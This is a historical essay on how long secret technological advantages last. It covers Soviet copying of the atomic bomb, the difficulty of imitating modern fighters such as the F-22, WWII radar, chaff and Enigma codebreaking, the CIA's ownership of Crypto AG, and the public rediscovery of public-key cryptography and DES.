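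The Soviet bomber of the time, the Tu-4, was a copy of the American B-29. In 1950 the CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* judged that the Soviet Union had, or could easily produce, enough of these aircraft and crews to attempt attacks on every important American target. But the design's range was too short for crews to attack most American cities from Soviet bases and return home. The CIA also doubted that the bombers could get through an alert air defence.

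Losing the monopoly led the United States to build weapons faster. Truman ordered more production of uranium and plutonium for weapons in the autumn of 1949 and raised it again in October 1950 and January 1952. The stockpile passed 1,000 bombs by the end of 1952 (Njolstad 1994, *In Search of Superiority*). After the Soviet test, war planners also made it the air force's first task to destroy the forces that could deliver Soviet bombs. By 1962 the United States had over 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,300, so the American lead had grown from fewer than 400 weapons to almost 24,000.

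The Soviet Union followed more closely with the hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic bomb ignites a much more powerful reaction. The United States tested a ten-megaton device on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the American one. It is still unclear whether spies helped this time, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

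As the Soviet arsenal grew, the larger American one became less useful as a threat, because a few hundred Soviet bombs could do intolerable damage. The CIA's 1950 paper gives the American military's estimates of what Soviet bombs would do if they reached selected targets. Between 10 and 50 would seriously disrupt mobilisation, 50 to 125 would prevent an immediate atomic attack on the Soviet Union, and about 200 might knock the United States out of the war. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 bombs during 1953 and to reach 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955.

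The CIA had no reliable estimate of how many bombs the Soviet Union would need to own in order to deliver 200. The intelligence offices of the State Department, army, navy and air force all dissented from the paper, on different grounds. American allies were in danger earlier than the United States, because the Soviet Union first concentrated on medium-range bombers and missiles that could strike American bases abroad.

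The Soviet threat to retaliate against American cities probably became credible in the mid-1950s. Holloway finds that by then the leaders of each nuclear state thought nuclear war unacceptable and knew that the others did too. At the Geneva summit in July 1955, Eisenhower told Soviet leaders that a country that used modern weapons risked destroying itself. An American first strike might still have destroyed much of the Soviet force, but neither side believed it could escape retaliation. The Soviet Union had needed four years to build a bomb and about six more to make the threat of retaliation credible.

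Even a few Soviet bombs had some influence before that. When Chinese leaders debated entering the Korean War in 1950, those in favour argued that their alliance with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would deter the United States from using its own bombs. The bomb probably mattered less in Stalin's decision to support the North Korean invasion that started the war. Holloway gives more weight to the Communist victory in China, which allowed the Chinese to pay more attention to Korea.

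### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that such rapid copying belongs to an earlier period. They count Stalin's Soviet Union, along with Imperial Germany and Imperial Japan, among the countries that found foreign weapons easy to imitate. Weapons have since become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 of 2015 used 5.6 million. Each new component can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

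A follower needs what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity: the laboratories, test sites, skilled workers and experience to turn a foreign design into a working weapon. During the Cold War, an American spy ring told the Soviet Union how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

Much of the knowledge is also tacit: people acquire it through experience and cannot fully write it down. The United States had great trouble remaking Fogbank, a material for its own nuclear warheads. It had kept few records, and almost all the people who knew how to make Fogbank in the 1980s had left. The work took ten years and more than $90 million.

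Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought* with China's response to the F-22, an American stealth fighter. The *Dreadnought*, which Britain commissioned in 1906, was faster than earlier battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who led its navy, opposed more powerful ships because their cost threatened his political support. German yards had known of the new type since 1903 but worked on obsolete designs until late 1905.

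Germany nevertheless built comparable ships within three to five years, though Britain still had the larger fleet. The steelmaker Krupp produced six-inch armour that protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the British hit with 2.45 per cent of their shots and the Germans with 2.3 per cent.

China had advantages that Germany lacked. Western aerospace companies had set up joint ventures there, and Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. Its stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22. The J-20 was easier to detect, especially from the side and rear, and it flew with stopgap engines because the intended ones were not ready.

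Imitation did not save China much money either. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20, against $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent, although at those prices it would be 16 to 30 per cent.

Germany was already a major industrial power, while China had only built combat aircraft to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China may have been slow partly because it started so far behind, so the comparison does not show that complexity alone made China slower. But Gilli and Gilli also cite Japan, which was a leader in high technology when it developed the F-2 fighter from the American F-16. Japan had worked with the United States on weapons for decades, yet the F-2 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much.

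The evidence on the J-20 is less certain than the record of Jutland, partly because some of it comes from anonymous Chinese sources. Gilli and Gilli also had little information about the aircraft's radar and data systems, so they inferred weaknesses there from reported problems with its flight-control software.

Robert Farley, who writes on military technology, replied in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that they had neglected the arms trade. He thinks countries may spread technology more effectively by producing weapons together than by stealing data. Some countries go without a weapon because they would rather spend the money elsewhere. Farley accepts that stealth is hard to copy, but he doubts that difficulty explains who built dreadnoughts.

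Farley also argued that China trails the United States in stealth but is ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli address this criticism in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019). A lead over the rest of the world gives China an advantage over its neighbours even if it never equals the United States. Gilli and Gilli had criticised Horowitz for writing that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and he debated the question with them in *Correspondence* (2019).

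More recent writers tend to rate China higher. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) finds that China made considerable progress in modernising its armed forces over two decades, and notes that its government has publicly set a goal of near-term technical parity with the American military. The National Interest's *China's New Sixth-Generation Fighter Jet Matters* describes Chinese aircraft electronics as comparable to those of the F-22 and F-35, though still behind. It predicts that China will combine nearly equal aircraft and ships with a strategy of keeping American forces at a distance, which would not require a perfect copy of the F-22.

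The Spectator's 2025 opinion article *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* goes further and claims that China has caught up with the West or passed it. It opens with a Pakistani officer's boast about an air battle with India and an American defence secretary's remark that Chinese hypersonic missiles could destroy aircraft carriers in twenty minutes. Neither shows how a J-20 would perform against an F-22. A missile that sinks carriers is a countermeasure, which China could build without being able to copy an American fighter.

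### What makes copying fast or slow

Copying is faster when the follower only has to reach a fixed standard than when it has to match a rival that keeps improving. A copied atomic bomb has to explode, but it does not have to be better than the original. The first Soviet bomb yielded 22 kilotons, and a somewhat weaker one would still have threatened a city. A copied fighter, however, may have to fight the original, so a small weakness in its engines or stealth can be fatal.

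Copying is also slower when the necessary knowledge is spread across many people. Dean said that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make an atomic bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it". More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, and a defector could bring a rival only a fraction of their combined knowledge. Trained AI models may be easier to copy than aircraft because they are stored as computer files, which are much easier to take whole.

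A follower saves time if its existing industries can do the work. Krupp already knew how to make excellent steel when Germany needed better armour. During the First World War, car makers moved into aircraft and tanks, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting production. But military jet engines now require machine tools more precise than any commercial company needs, so a country with a large car industry still has much to learn about making them.

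More money helps most when the follower knows what to do and has to do more of it. Stalin could send more prisoners to the uranium mines and give reactors priority over other construction. China spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 developing an engine for its combat aircraft, but an engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. Three years later, according to an anonymous source, engineers still had not found the main cause of its problems.

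Help from the original maker can speed up copying, as Farley argues, but it may not be enough. Russia licensed China to build its Su-27 fighter and trained Chinese workers to assemble it and make key materials. In 2004 China broke the agreement and began producing its own version. At one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, while the Su-27's needed one every 400. In 2016 China bought 24 fighters of a newer model from Russia.

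## Radar and codebreaking: advantages that can be lost by being used

A rival that cannot copy a technology may still be able to counter it, and it often learns how by watching the leader use it. The more the leader uses it, the more evidence the rival gets. A radar set sends out radio waves that the enemy can pick up, and an aircraft carrying the set may crash in enemy territory. Codebreaking gives off no signal, but a navy whose submarines keep failing to find their targets may suspect that someone is reading its messages and change its ciphers.

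### The system around Chain Home

Radar sends out a short pulse of radio waves, detects an aircraft by the echo, and measures its distance by timing that echo. Radio waves travel 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so an echo that returns after that long comes from an aircraft 150 kilometres away. Chain Home, the line of radar stations that Britain began operating along its coasts in 1938, had a range of about 160 kilometres. A bomber flying at 300 kilometres an hour took about 32 minutes to cover that distance.

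Germany also had working radar when the war began, and its sets were in some ways better. Britain's Chain Home used wavelengths of roughly 5 to 15 metres, which required tall fixed masts, and it could not follow aircraft after they crossed the coast. The German Freya and Würzburg sets used much shorter waves and were small enough to move. Britain's advantage in 1940 came largely from how it used the readings.

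British tests before the war had shown that reports could reach the fighters too late to be useful. The Royal Air Force therefore built a network of dedicated telephone lines, known as the Dowding system after Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command. Radar operators phoned each sighting to a filter room, where staff combined the readings of neighbouring stations into a single track. They passed the track to operations rooms, where controllers directed the fighters by radio. Ground observers followed the raid inland by eye and ear. The bombers came 25 kilometres closer every five minutes, so a delay of half an hour would have made the radar almost useless.

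Early warning let pilots wait on the ground until a raid approached, instead of tiring themselves on patrols. Britain could not hide its radar masts, which were more than 100 metres tall, and German aircraft bombed several of the stations in August 1940. But German commanders underestimated how much the stations mattered and soon turned to other targets. The system also relied on a telephone network and trained staff, which no simple device could counter, so Britain could use it for months without giving the Germans an easy way to defeat it.

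### How Germany answered the magnetron

Britain's next lead in radar depended much more on a single component. In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, built the first cavity magnetron, a hollowed-out copper block that produces powerful radio waves about ten centimetres long. A small aerial can focus waves this short. A dish one metre across can focus ten-centimetre waves into a beam about six degrees wide, but it can barely focus the 1.5-metre waves of earlier airborne radar.

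In March 1941, experiments with a magnetron radar in an aircraft showed that water, open country and towns returned recognisably different echoes. British engineers used this finding to build H2S, a radar that gave bomber crews a rough map of the ground at night or through cloud. Some officials did not want to send it over Germany, because the Germans could recover the magnetron from a crashed bomber. A magnetron is a solid piece of copper, so an explosive charge could wreck the aircraft and still leave pieces that showed how it worked. The government accepted the risk, and bombers first used H2S over Germany on the night of 30 January 1943.

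Three nights later, a Stirling bomber with an H2S set crashed near Rotterdam. German investigators recovered the set, and the electronics firm Telefunken received orders to study the wreckage and build six replicas. Germany could now build a detector for the British signals or magnetron radars of its own.

The detector, called Naxos, was ready in September 1943, seven months after the crash. Night-fighter crews used one version to find bombers by their H2S signals, and crews of German submarines (U-boats) used another to detect nearby aircraft carrying radar. The copy took much longer. Germany's first night-fighter radar with a magnetron, the FuG 240 Berlin, entered service in April 1945, 26 months after the crash, and only about 25 sets were used before the war ended.

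A radar detector is easier to build than a radar because it needs no transmitter. An enemy with a good detector can also detect the radar from further away than the radar can detect him, because the radar's waves weaken on the way to the target and again on the way back. Doubling the distance cuts the signal reaching the target to a quarter, but it cuts the echo returning to the radar to a sixteenth. Bomber Command eventually told crews to leave their H2S radar off for much of the flight, so the Germans had reduced its value long before they had a comparable radar in service.

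Germany took seven months to field Naxos, a receiver that could detect ten-centimetre radar, and that was still too long for the U-boats. Since 1942 they had carried Metox, a receiver that could pick up the 1.5-metre waves of older British radar but not the new ten-centimetre waves. British aircraft began hunting them with a modified H2S radar in the spring of 1943. In May, four months before Naxos arrived, the German navy withdrew its U-boats from the North Atlantic after heavy losses. British warships had carried magnetron radar since 1941 without giving the design away, probably in part because sets lost at sea sank where the Germans could not recover them.

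### Why both sides held back chaff

Chaff is a radar countermeasure so simple that other countries are likely to copy it within weeks of its first use. An aircraft drops thousands of thin strips of metal foil, each about half as long as the radar's waves. A strip of that length reflects the waves strongly, and a cloud of them fills the radar screen with false echoes. The Würzburg radar used waves of about 53 centimetres, so the strips had to be about 27 centimetres long.

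By 1942, Britain and Germany had both tested chaff, which the British called Window and the Germans called Düppel, and each kept it secret from the other. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, restricted work on Düppel. British bomber commanders wanted to use Window, but others warned that German bombers could then use chaff against British defences. The British held Window back for more than a year while they lost aircraft to radar-guided guns and fighters.

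Germany thus delayed a British advantage without making a threat or showing that it had the same device, because the British held back chaff in the expectation that Germany would copy it. Both sides had misjudged the benefit of secrecy, since each already knew how to make chaff. The balance had also changed by the summer of 1943, when Germany had far fewer bombers to send against Britain and Britain had newer radars that were harder to confuse.

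On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 British bombers set out for Hamburg and dropped Window on the way. Twelve did not return, a loss of 1.5 per cent. Bomber Command had lost almost 5 per cent in its raids on the Ruhr over the previous months, a rate that would have meant about 37 aircraft lost that night. British and American attacks over the following days killed up to 41,000 people in the city.

The Germans adapted quickly. They sent up single-seat day fighters, whose pilots looked for bombers by the light of searchlights and fires, and added circuits to their radars to help tell aircraft from foil. They also equipped night fighters with the SN-2 radar, which used waves several metres long, so the existing strips were far too short to confuse it. On 30 March 1944 they shot down or fatally damaged 95 of the 795 bombers that set out for Nuremberg, although moonlight and a long, straight route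 also made the bombers easier to find. That July a German crew landed by mistake at a British airfield with an SN-2 on board, and the British began dropping longer strips. German bombers had meanwhile used Düppel over Britain, as the British had feared, but they came in small numbers.

### What the British needed to read Enigma

The German armed forces enciphered their radio messages with Enigma, a machine that replaced each letter with another using a plugboard and rotating wheels called rotors. The rotors moved with each keystroke, so the same letter came out differently each time. In *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, Erskine describes how Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, needed much more than clever mathematics to read the navy's version.

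To read German naval Enigma messages, the codebreakers at Bletchley needed the wiring of eight rotors. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had worked out the first five, and Poland gave the results to Britain in August 1939. British forces took two more from the crew of a sunken U-boat in February 1940 and captured the eighth that August. Bletchley still could not read the messages, because it also had to find each day's settings. The navy used three of its eight rotors at a time, which allowed 336 arrangements, compared with 60 for the army and air force, which had five rotors.

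Bletchley searched the arrangements with bombes, electromechanical machines that tested which settings could turn a guessed phrase into the intercepted text. The codebreakers called such a guess a crib, and the bombes could not work without one. Some of the best cribs came from messages that the German navy sent both in Enigma and in a simpler cipher for units without an Enigma machine. British aircraft laid mines in sea lanes so that the Germans would have to report, in both ciphers, when they had cleared them.

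In mid-1941 raiders seized current keys from two German weather ships, which let Bletchley read the main naval cipher without delay in June and July. From August it could find the keys by its own methods. The Admiralty used the decrypted messages, part of the intelligence codenamed Ultra, to steer convoys away from waiting U-boats. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992), who had worked at Bletchley, calls reading the cipher the basis of the first victory over the U-boats.

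As with radar, having the information did not guarantee being able to act on it. In May 1941 decrypts gave the defenders of Crete full details of the German attack in good time. They still lost the island, though they inflicted heavy losses on the Germans.

### The blackout of 1942

On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using a new Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley could not read their messages again until 13 December. The German navy had made the change as a precaution, with no proof that anyone was reading its messages.

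The extra rotor was only part of the problem, since Bletchley had already worked out its wiring in December 1941. The U-boats also received a separate cipher, and the German navy had just replaced the codebook for their short weather reports, which had been Bletchley's source of cribs. On 30 October 1942 British sailors took the new weather codebook from U-559 before it sank in the Mediterranean. Lieutenant Anthony Fasson and Able Seaman Colin Grazier went down with the submarine.

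The codebook showed that U-boats were mistakenly leaving the fourth rotor in a neutral position when they sent weather reports, which made the new machine work like the old three-rotor one. A bombe needed about 17 hours to test 60 rotor arrangements on a three-rotor machine. With the fourth rotor in full use, repeating the search for each of that rotor's 26 positions would have taken about 442 hours, or 18 days. Erskine thinks that without the material from U-559, Bletchley could not have broken the cipher before faster bombes arrived in June 1943, if then.

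Losses of merchant ships during the blackout look like a measure of what the decrypts were worth.

| Period | Could Bletchley read the Atlantic U-boats' messages? | Average sunk by U-boats per month (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| March–June 1941 | Promptly only from June | 282,000 |
| July–December 1941 | Yes | 120,000 |
| January 1942 | Yes | 327,000 |
| February–November 1942 | No | 561,000 |
| December 1942–February 1943 | From 13 December, with delays | 298,000 |
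| March 1943 | Yes, after a gap of nine days | 627,000 |

Average losses during the blackout were almost five times those of late 1941. But losses had already nearly tripled in January 1942, while Bletchley was still reading the messages. The United States had entered the war in December, and U-boats had begun sinking ships off its coast, where many sailed without a convoy. Codebreaking could do little for these ships because nobody was routing them around the U-boats. Germany's U-boat fleet was also growing every month.

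Losses were high in March 1943 too, even though Bletchley soon recovered from another change of the weather codebook. According to Hinsley, there were by then so many U-boats in the Atlantic that convoys could no longer steer around them. The best evidence that the decrypts helped comes from the previous winter. U-boats returned to the convoy routes in the autumn of 1942 and sank far more ships there. After Bletchley broke the cipher, sinkings fell sharply, even though the number of U-boats on patrol kept rising. Winter storms may have contributed to the decline.

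Estimates of the tonnage saved by decrypts are rough. Hinsley estimates about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships, for the second half of 1941. Erskine considers an estimate of 1.5 to 2 million tons for that period too simple, though he accepts that the savings were large. Germany had moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean in those months, which would have reduced Atlantic losses anyway. For December 1942 and January 1943 together, Erskine thinks the decrypts probably helped save 500,000 to 750,000 tons.

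### Cover stories and German codebreakers

The British tried to hide Ultra from the Germans by giving them another explanation for whatever it made possible. Before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, they usually flew an aircraft within sight of it so that the enemy would blame air reconnaissance. They did the same before the battle of Matapan in March 1941, when decrypts had warned them that the Italian fleet was coming out. For a time they also disguised decrypts as reports from a spy called Boniface, in case the enemy learned of the reports. When they captured U-110 in May 1941, they kept its crew below deck on a British ship while a boarding party collected the secret papers, and the German navy assumed that the papers had sunk with the boat.

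These precautions had drawbacks. An enemy convoy might escape if bad weather kept the aircraft away, and few officers could know where the information came from. Bletchley also did almost all the decryption in Britain, which delayed reports to commanders abroad. Steering Allied convoys away from U-boats was relatively unlikely to expose the codebreaking, because a submarine commander who saw no ships had little reason to suspect anything. The United States Navy took a greater risk in 1943, when it used decrypts to find and sink many of the submarine tankers that refuelled other U-boats.

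The German navy twice investigated whether Enigma had been broken and decided that it was secure. In 1941 Erhard Maertens, its head of naval intelligence, attributed suspicious losses to British direction-finding, which locates a ship by its radio transmissions. This was plausible because the British did use direction-finding to locate U-boats. After the capture of an H2S set, German officers had another way to explain their submarine losses without concluding that Enigma had been broken.

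But an enemy can respond to its losses without understanding what caused them. In 1941 the British used decrypts of Italian messages to sink so many ships on the way to North Africa that Germany sent more aircraft and U-boats to the Mediterranean. These forces attacked Malta, the island base for many of the British strikes. Hinsley judges that the reinforcements cancelled out the value of the shipping decrypts for a time, although the Axis still did not know the British were reading its ciphers.

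The British were just as confident about their own ciphers. In early 1942 German naval codebreakers began to read a cipher that Britain, the United States and Canada used for Atlantic convoys. They often learned a convoy's route in time to place U-boats across it. Between February and December 1942, Germany could often read Allied convoy messages while Bletchley could not read those of the Atlantic U-boats. This is another reason not to attribute all of that year's losses to the fourth rotor. Britain replaced the cipher in June 1943, after decrypted German messages helped convince the Admiralty that the enemy was reading it. The Germans also read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo from January to June 1942, which helped General Erwin Rommel advance towards Egypt.

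Most people learned of Ultra only in the 1970s. Until then, as Hinsley points out, official histories and memoirs described what Ultra had made possible without mentioning Ultra. He thinks that without it the invasion of Normandy might have been delayed from 1944 to 1946, but he warns that nobody can test this estimate, because Britain and the United States would have changed their plans in ways that nobody can now reconstruct.

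### The Soviet cipher changes of 1948

After the war, American and British codebreakers turned to the Soviet Union. *The Korean War* (2005), an account of American codebreaking, says they read messages of the Soviet armed forces, police and industry, and compares the results to the successes of the Second World War. Then in 1948 the Soviet Union changed one system after another, until the codebreakers could read none of them. They called this "Black Friday", though the changes took several months. PuzzCulture's *Puzzle History* describes a more sudden change, in which dummy traffic replaced military, naval and police messages on 1 November. The change was so complete that the British and American governments briefly wondered whether the Soviet Union was preparing for war. Real messages returned the following spring, in much better ciphers.

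This loss came from espionage rather than careless use of the advantage. William Weisband, a Soviet agent since 1934, worked inside the American codebreaking organisation and told Moscow how much the Americans could read. CrimeReads names the British intelligence officer Kim Philby as another possible informant, since he also spied for Moscow and worked with the Americans on Soviet messages. Gonzalez (2020), in *William Weisband*, ranks the episode as a major Soviet intelligence success. A cover story does not protect against such an informant, because he knows where the intelligence really comes from.

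The consequences lasted much longer than the advantage had. The codebreakers had taken about three years to break the systems, and by some accounts they needed almost thirty more to regain regular access to the most important ones. They had no warning of North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950, which Stalin had approved. The Soviet Union still sent huge numbers of unencrypted messages, and a study by the National Security Agency (NSA), which took over American codebreaking in 1952, explains how analysts learned about the country from them. But people seldom put their most important secrets in such messages.

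### Crypto AG

The CIA kept a similar advantage for nearly half a century by owning Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that made cipher equipment for governments. According to the German broadcaster DW, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, signed a secret agreement in Munich in 1970 to run the firm together. Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, draws on an internal CIA history and a German one to report that the agencies chose the firm's staff, weakened the ciphers in its machines and decided where to sell them. More than 120 countries bought equipment, including Iran, India and Pakistan.

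The customers paid for machines that let the two agencies read their messages. At times, including in the 1980s, Crypto AG's customers accounted for about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The United States monitored Iran's leaders during the hostage crisis of 1979 and passed information about Argentina's forces to Britain during the Falklands War of 1982.

The CIA could not do the same to its main rivals, the Soviet Union and China. Both suspected that the firm had ties to the West and never bought its machines, although American analysts learned something about both countries from the messages of governments that dealt with them. The CIA's advantage lasted longest over countries that were less able to examine a cipher machine or build a secure one.

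Even these customers had reasons to be suspicious. Documents released in the 1970s revealed a correspondence between the firm's founder and an American codebreaker. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by describing Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin discotheque. His description suggested to Libya and others that the United States could read Libya's messages. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, who did not know that the machines he sold were insecure, and the publicity badly damaged the firm. Soon afterwards the BND sold its share to the CIA because it thought exposure too likely. The CIA continued the operation until 2018.

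GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, confirms much of this. The committee obtained the CIA history and found it authentic, though it contained errors about Switzerland. It also found that Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned the firm. The Swiss service collected technical details so that it could read the messages too, rather than exposing the owners. The committee believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect the firm's equipment and influence its design. Foreign customers generally had to rely on Switzerland's reputation as a neutral country.

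### How long each advantage lasted

The advantages in these cases lasted from a few months to nearly five decades. Some dates are approximate because an advantage can fade gradually as the enemy adapts.

| Advantage | Period | Duration | What ended or reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2S without a German detector | January–September 1943 | 8 months | A crashed bomber |
| Window against German night fighters | July 1943–early 1944 | About 6 months | A radar on another wavelength |
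| First British reading of Atlantic U-boat messages | June 1941–January 1942 | 8 months | A new machine and codebook |
| German reading of the Allied convoy cipher | Early 1942–June 1943 | About 16 months | A new cipher |
| American and British reading of Soviet ciphers | About 1945–1948 | About 3 years | A spy |
| Crypto AG under CIA ownership | 1970–2018 | 48 years | The spread of other encryption |

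Crypto AG lasted so long because its customers did not know that the CIA could read their messages. A government that learned the truth could have stopped using the machines at once, as the Soviet Union did with its ciphers in 1948. Rumours were less useful because they did not identify which part of the machine was weak, and a country without good cryptographers could not easily check. Customers eventually needed the firm less because strong civilian encryption had become widely available.

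Secrecy alone does not explain the differences, since the German navy locked Bletchley out for ten months without knowing that Bletchley had been reading its messages. Armed forces regularly change their ciphers as a precaution, so codebreakers have to keep breaking new ones. At Crypto AG, the agencies helped design each new generation of machines, so a customer who bought a newer model was often no safer.

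The list is also biased towards secrets that came out. Historians know about Crypto AG because someone gave journalists the CIA's own history of the operation, and similar operations may still be secret. Secret advantages could therefore last longer on average than these cases suggest.

The secrecy that made such an advantage last also limited how its owner could use it. Washington could have threatened Moscow with the atomic bomb because Soviet leaders knew about it, but it could not threaten Iran or Argentina with codebreaking they did not know about. The CIA could use what it read to prepare better for negotiations or help an ally at war, but it could not demand anything from either country in return for no longer reading its messages.

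## How public cryptography reduced the secret lead of state agencies

For most of the twentieth century, governments employed nearly everyone who knew how to make and break good ciphers. In the 1970s, researchers at universities and companies began to rediscover state agencies' ideas and publish them. The agencies probably still knew more for many years. But by about 2000, anyone with a computer could use a cipher that, as far as outsiders know, no state can break.

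### Agreeing on a key in public

Encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it. The sender combines the message with a secret number, called a key, and the recipient uses a key to reverse the process. In older systems both people needed the same key, so someone had to deliver it secretly beforehand. If 1,000 people want to write to each other privately, they need 499,500 keys, one for each pair. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, writes in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (2008) that managing the armed forces' keys in the 1960s took a great deal of labour, and that the growth of the networks was making it less secure.

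Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a solution in 1976. Two people, Alice and Bob, can agree on a key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. Here is an example with small numbers:

1. Alice and Bob openly agree on a prime number, 23, and a base, 5.
2. Alice secretly chooses 3. She works out 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 10.
3. Bob secretly chooses 7. He works out 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 17.
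4. Alice works out 17³ = 4,913, divides by 23 and gets the remainder 14.
5. Bob works out 10⁷ = 10,000,000, divides by 23 and also gets 14.

Both now have the key 14, the remainder when 5²¹ is divided by 23. The eavesdropper has heard 23, 5, 10 and 17, but neither secret number. With a prime as small as 23, she could try every power of 5 until she got a remainder of 10. Real systems often use primes of about 600 digits. A computer can still do Alice's and Bob's calculations in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to work back from the remainder to the power.

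### GCHQ's unpublished discovery

James Ellis, another GCHQ employee, had already proved that secret communication without a shared key was possible. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that he and everyone else had assumed it was impossible. He changed his mind after reading a Bell Telephone report from 1944, which suggested that a person receiving a phone call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the recipient knew what he had added and could subtract it. Ellis realised that nobody had to send the recipient a secret if the recipient took part in the encryption. His proof of January 1970 used impossibly large tables of numbers, and he left it to better mathematicians to find a practical method.

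Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large primes and sends out the product, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. Only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt the message, and finding them from the product is extremely hard. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described essentially the same method, which became known as RSA, in April 1977. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, devised the exchange that Alice and Bob used above, but he did not write it up until August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman published it.

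GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret until December 1997, and the evidence that it got there first comes mostly from its own papers. Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. It is unclear how much Britain gained from its head start, because Ellis deliberately left any uses of the method out of his account. He also admitted that the agencies had not anticipated one of the public systems, by Ralph Merkle and Hellman, though that system turned out to be weak.

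GCHQ had shared the secret with the NSA, its American counterpart. *Non-Secret Encryption*, an NSA history by Bomgardner, cites an internal memorandum from October 1976 that concluded the secret was out. In 1979 an NSA mathematician, Robert Kibler, warned that the agency's technical advantage would certainly erode as outsiders discovered and spread ideas the agency believed only it knew. Diffie and Hellman had not known about the British work, so tighter security at GCHQ would not have kept the idea from them.

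### The Data Encryption Standard

Public-key methods are slow, so most systems use them only to agree on a key and then encrypt the message with a faster cipher. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977, was the most widely used civilian cipher for about two decades. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) traces DES to a bank that asked IBM to protect the messages sent by cash machines. The NSA advised IBM on the design and wanted a cipher that was strong in some ways and weak in another.

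The weakness was the length of the key. A key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. According to an NSA history quoted by SolarSPELL, an educational library, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56, which allows 72 million billion keys, 256 times as many as 48 bits. In 1977 Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. A large intelligence agency could have afforded one, but few criminals could.

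The strength was protection against differential cryptanalysis, an attack the public did not yet know about. The attacker gets the victim's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a way he has chosen, then compares the results. DES combines both messages with the same key bits, so those bits cancel out in the difference. DES also uses fixed tables to replace six bits with four. Coppersmith gives an example in which one of the 16 possible output differences appears a quarter of the time, rather than the one time in sixteen expected from an even spread. By following such biases through the cipher's 16 rounds, the attacker can work out the key.

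The IBM team that designed DES knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the cipher's tables to make this attack very difficult. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret, because explaining them would have revealed the attack and reduced the American lead in cryptography. Many outsiders suspected that the tables hid a deliberate flaw. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) described an attack that broke a shortened, eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. But the best such attack on all 16 rounds required the victim's machine to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of text chosen by the attacker.

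| Discovery | Known secretly | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Diffie–Hellman exchange | August 1976 or earlier | November 1976 | At least 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | About 16 years |

The public took longest to discover the attack on ciphers, perhaps because breaking ciphers was the agencies' main business. Designers who did not know about the attack were at a disadvantage. In 1988 and 1990, researchers used early forms of it against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

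### Secrecy orders and export controls

The American government also tried to stop cryptography from spreading. A 1951 law let it forbid inventors to disclose the contents of their patent applications. In 1978 it used this power against George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device, and against the inventors of a voice scrambler in Seattle. Both cases caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew the orders within months. The law also could not stop a mathematician who published without applying for a patent. The NSA later settled for asking academics to show it their papers voluntarily.

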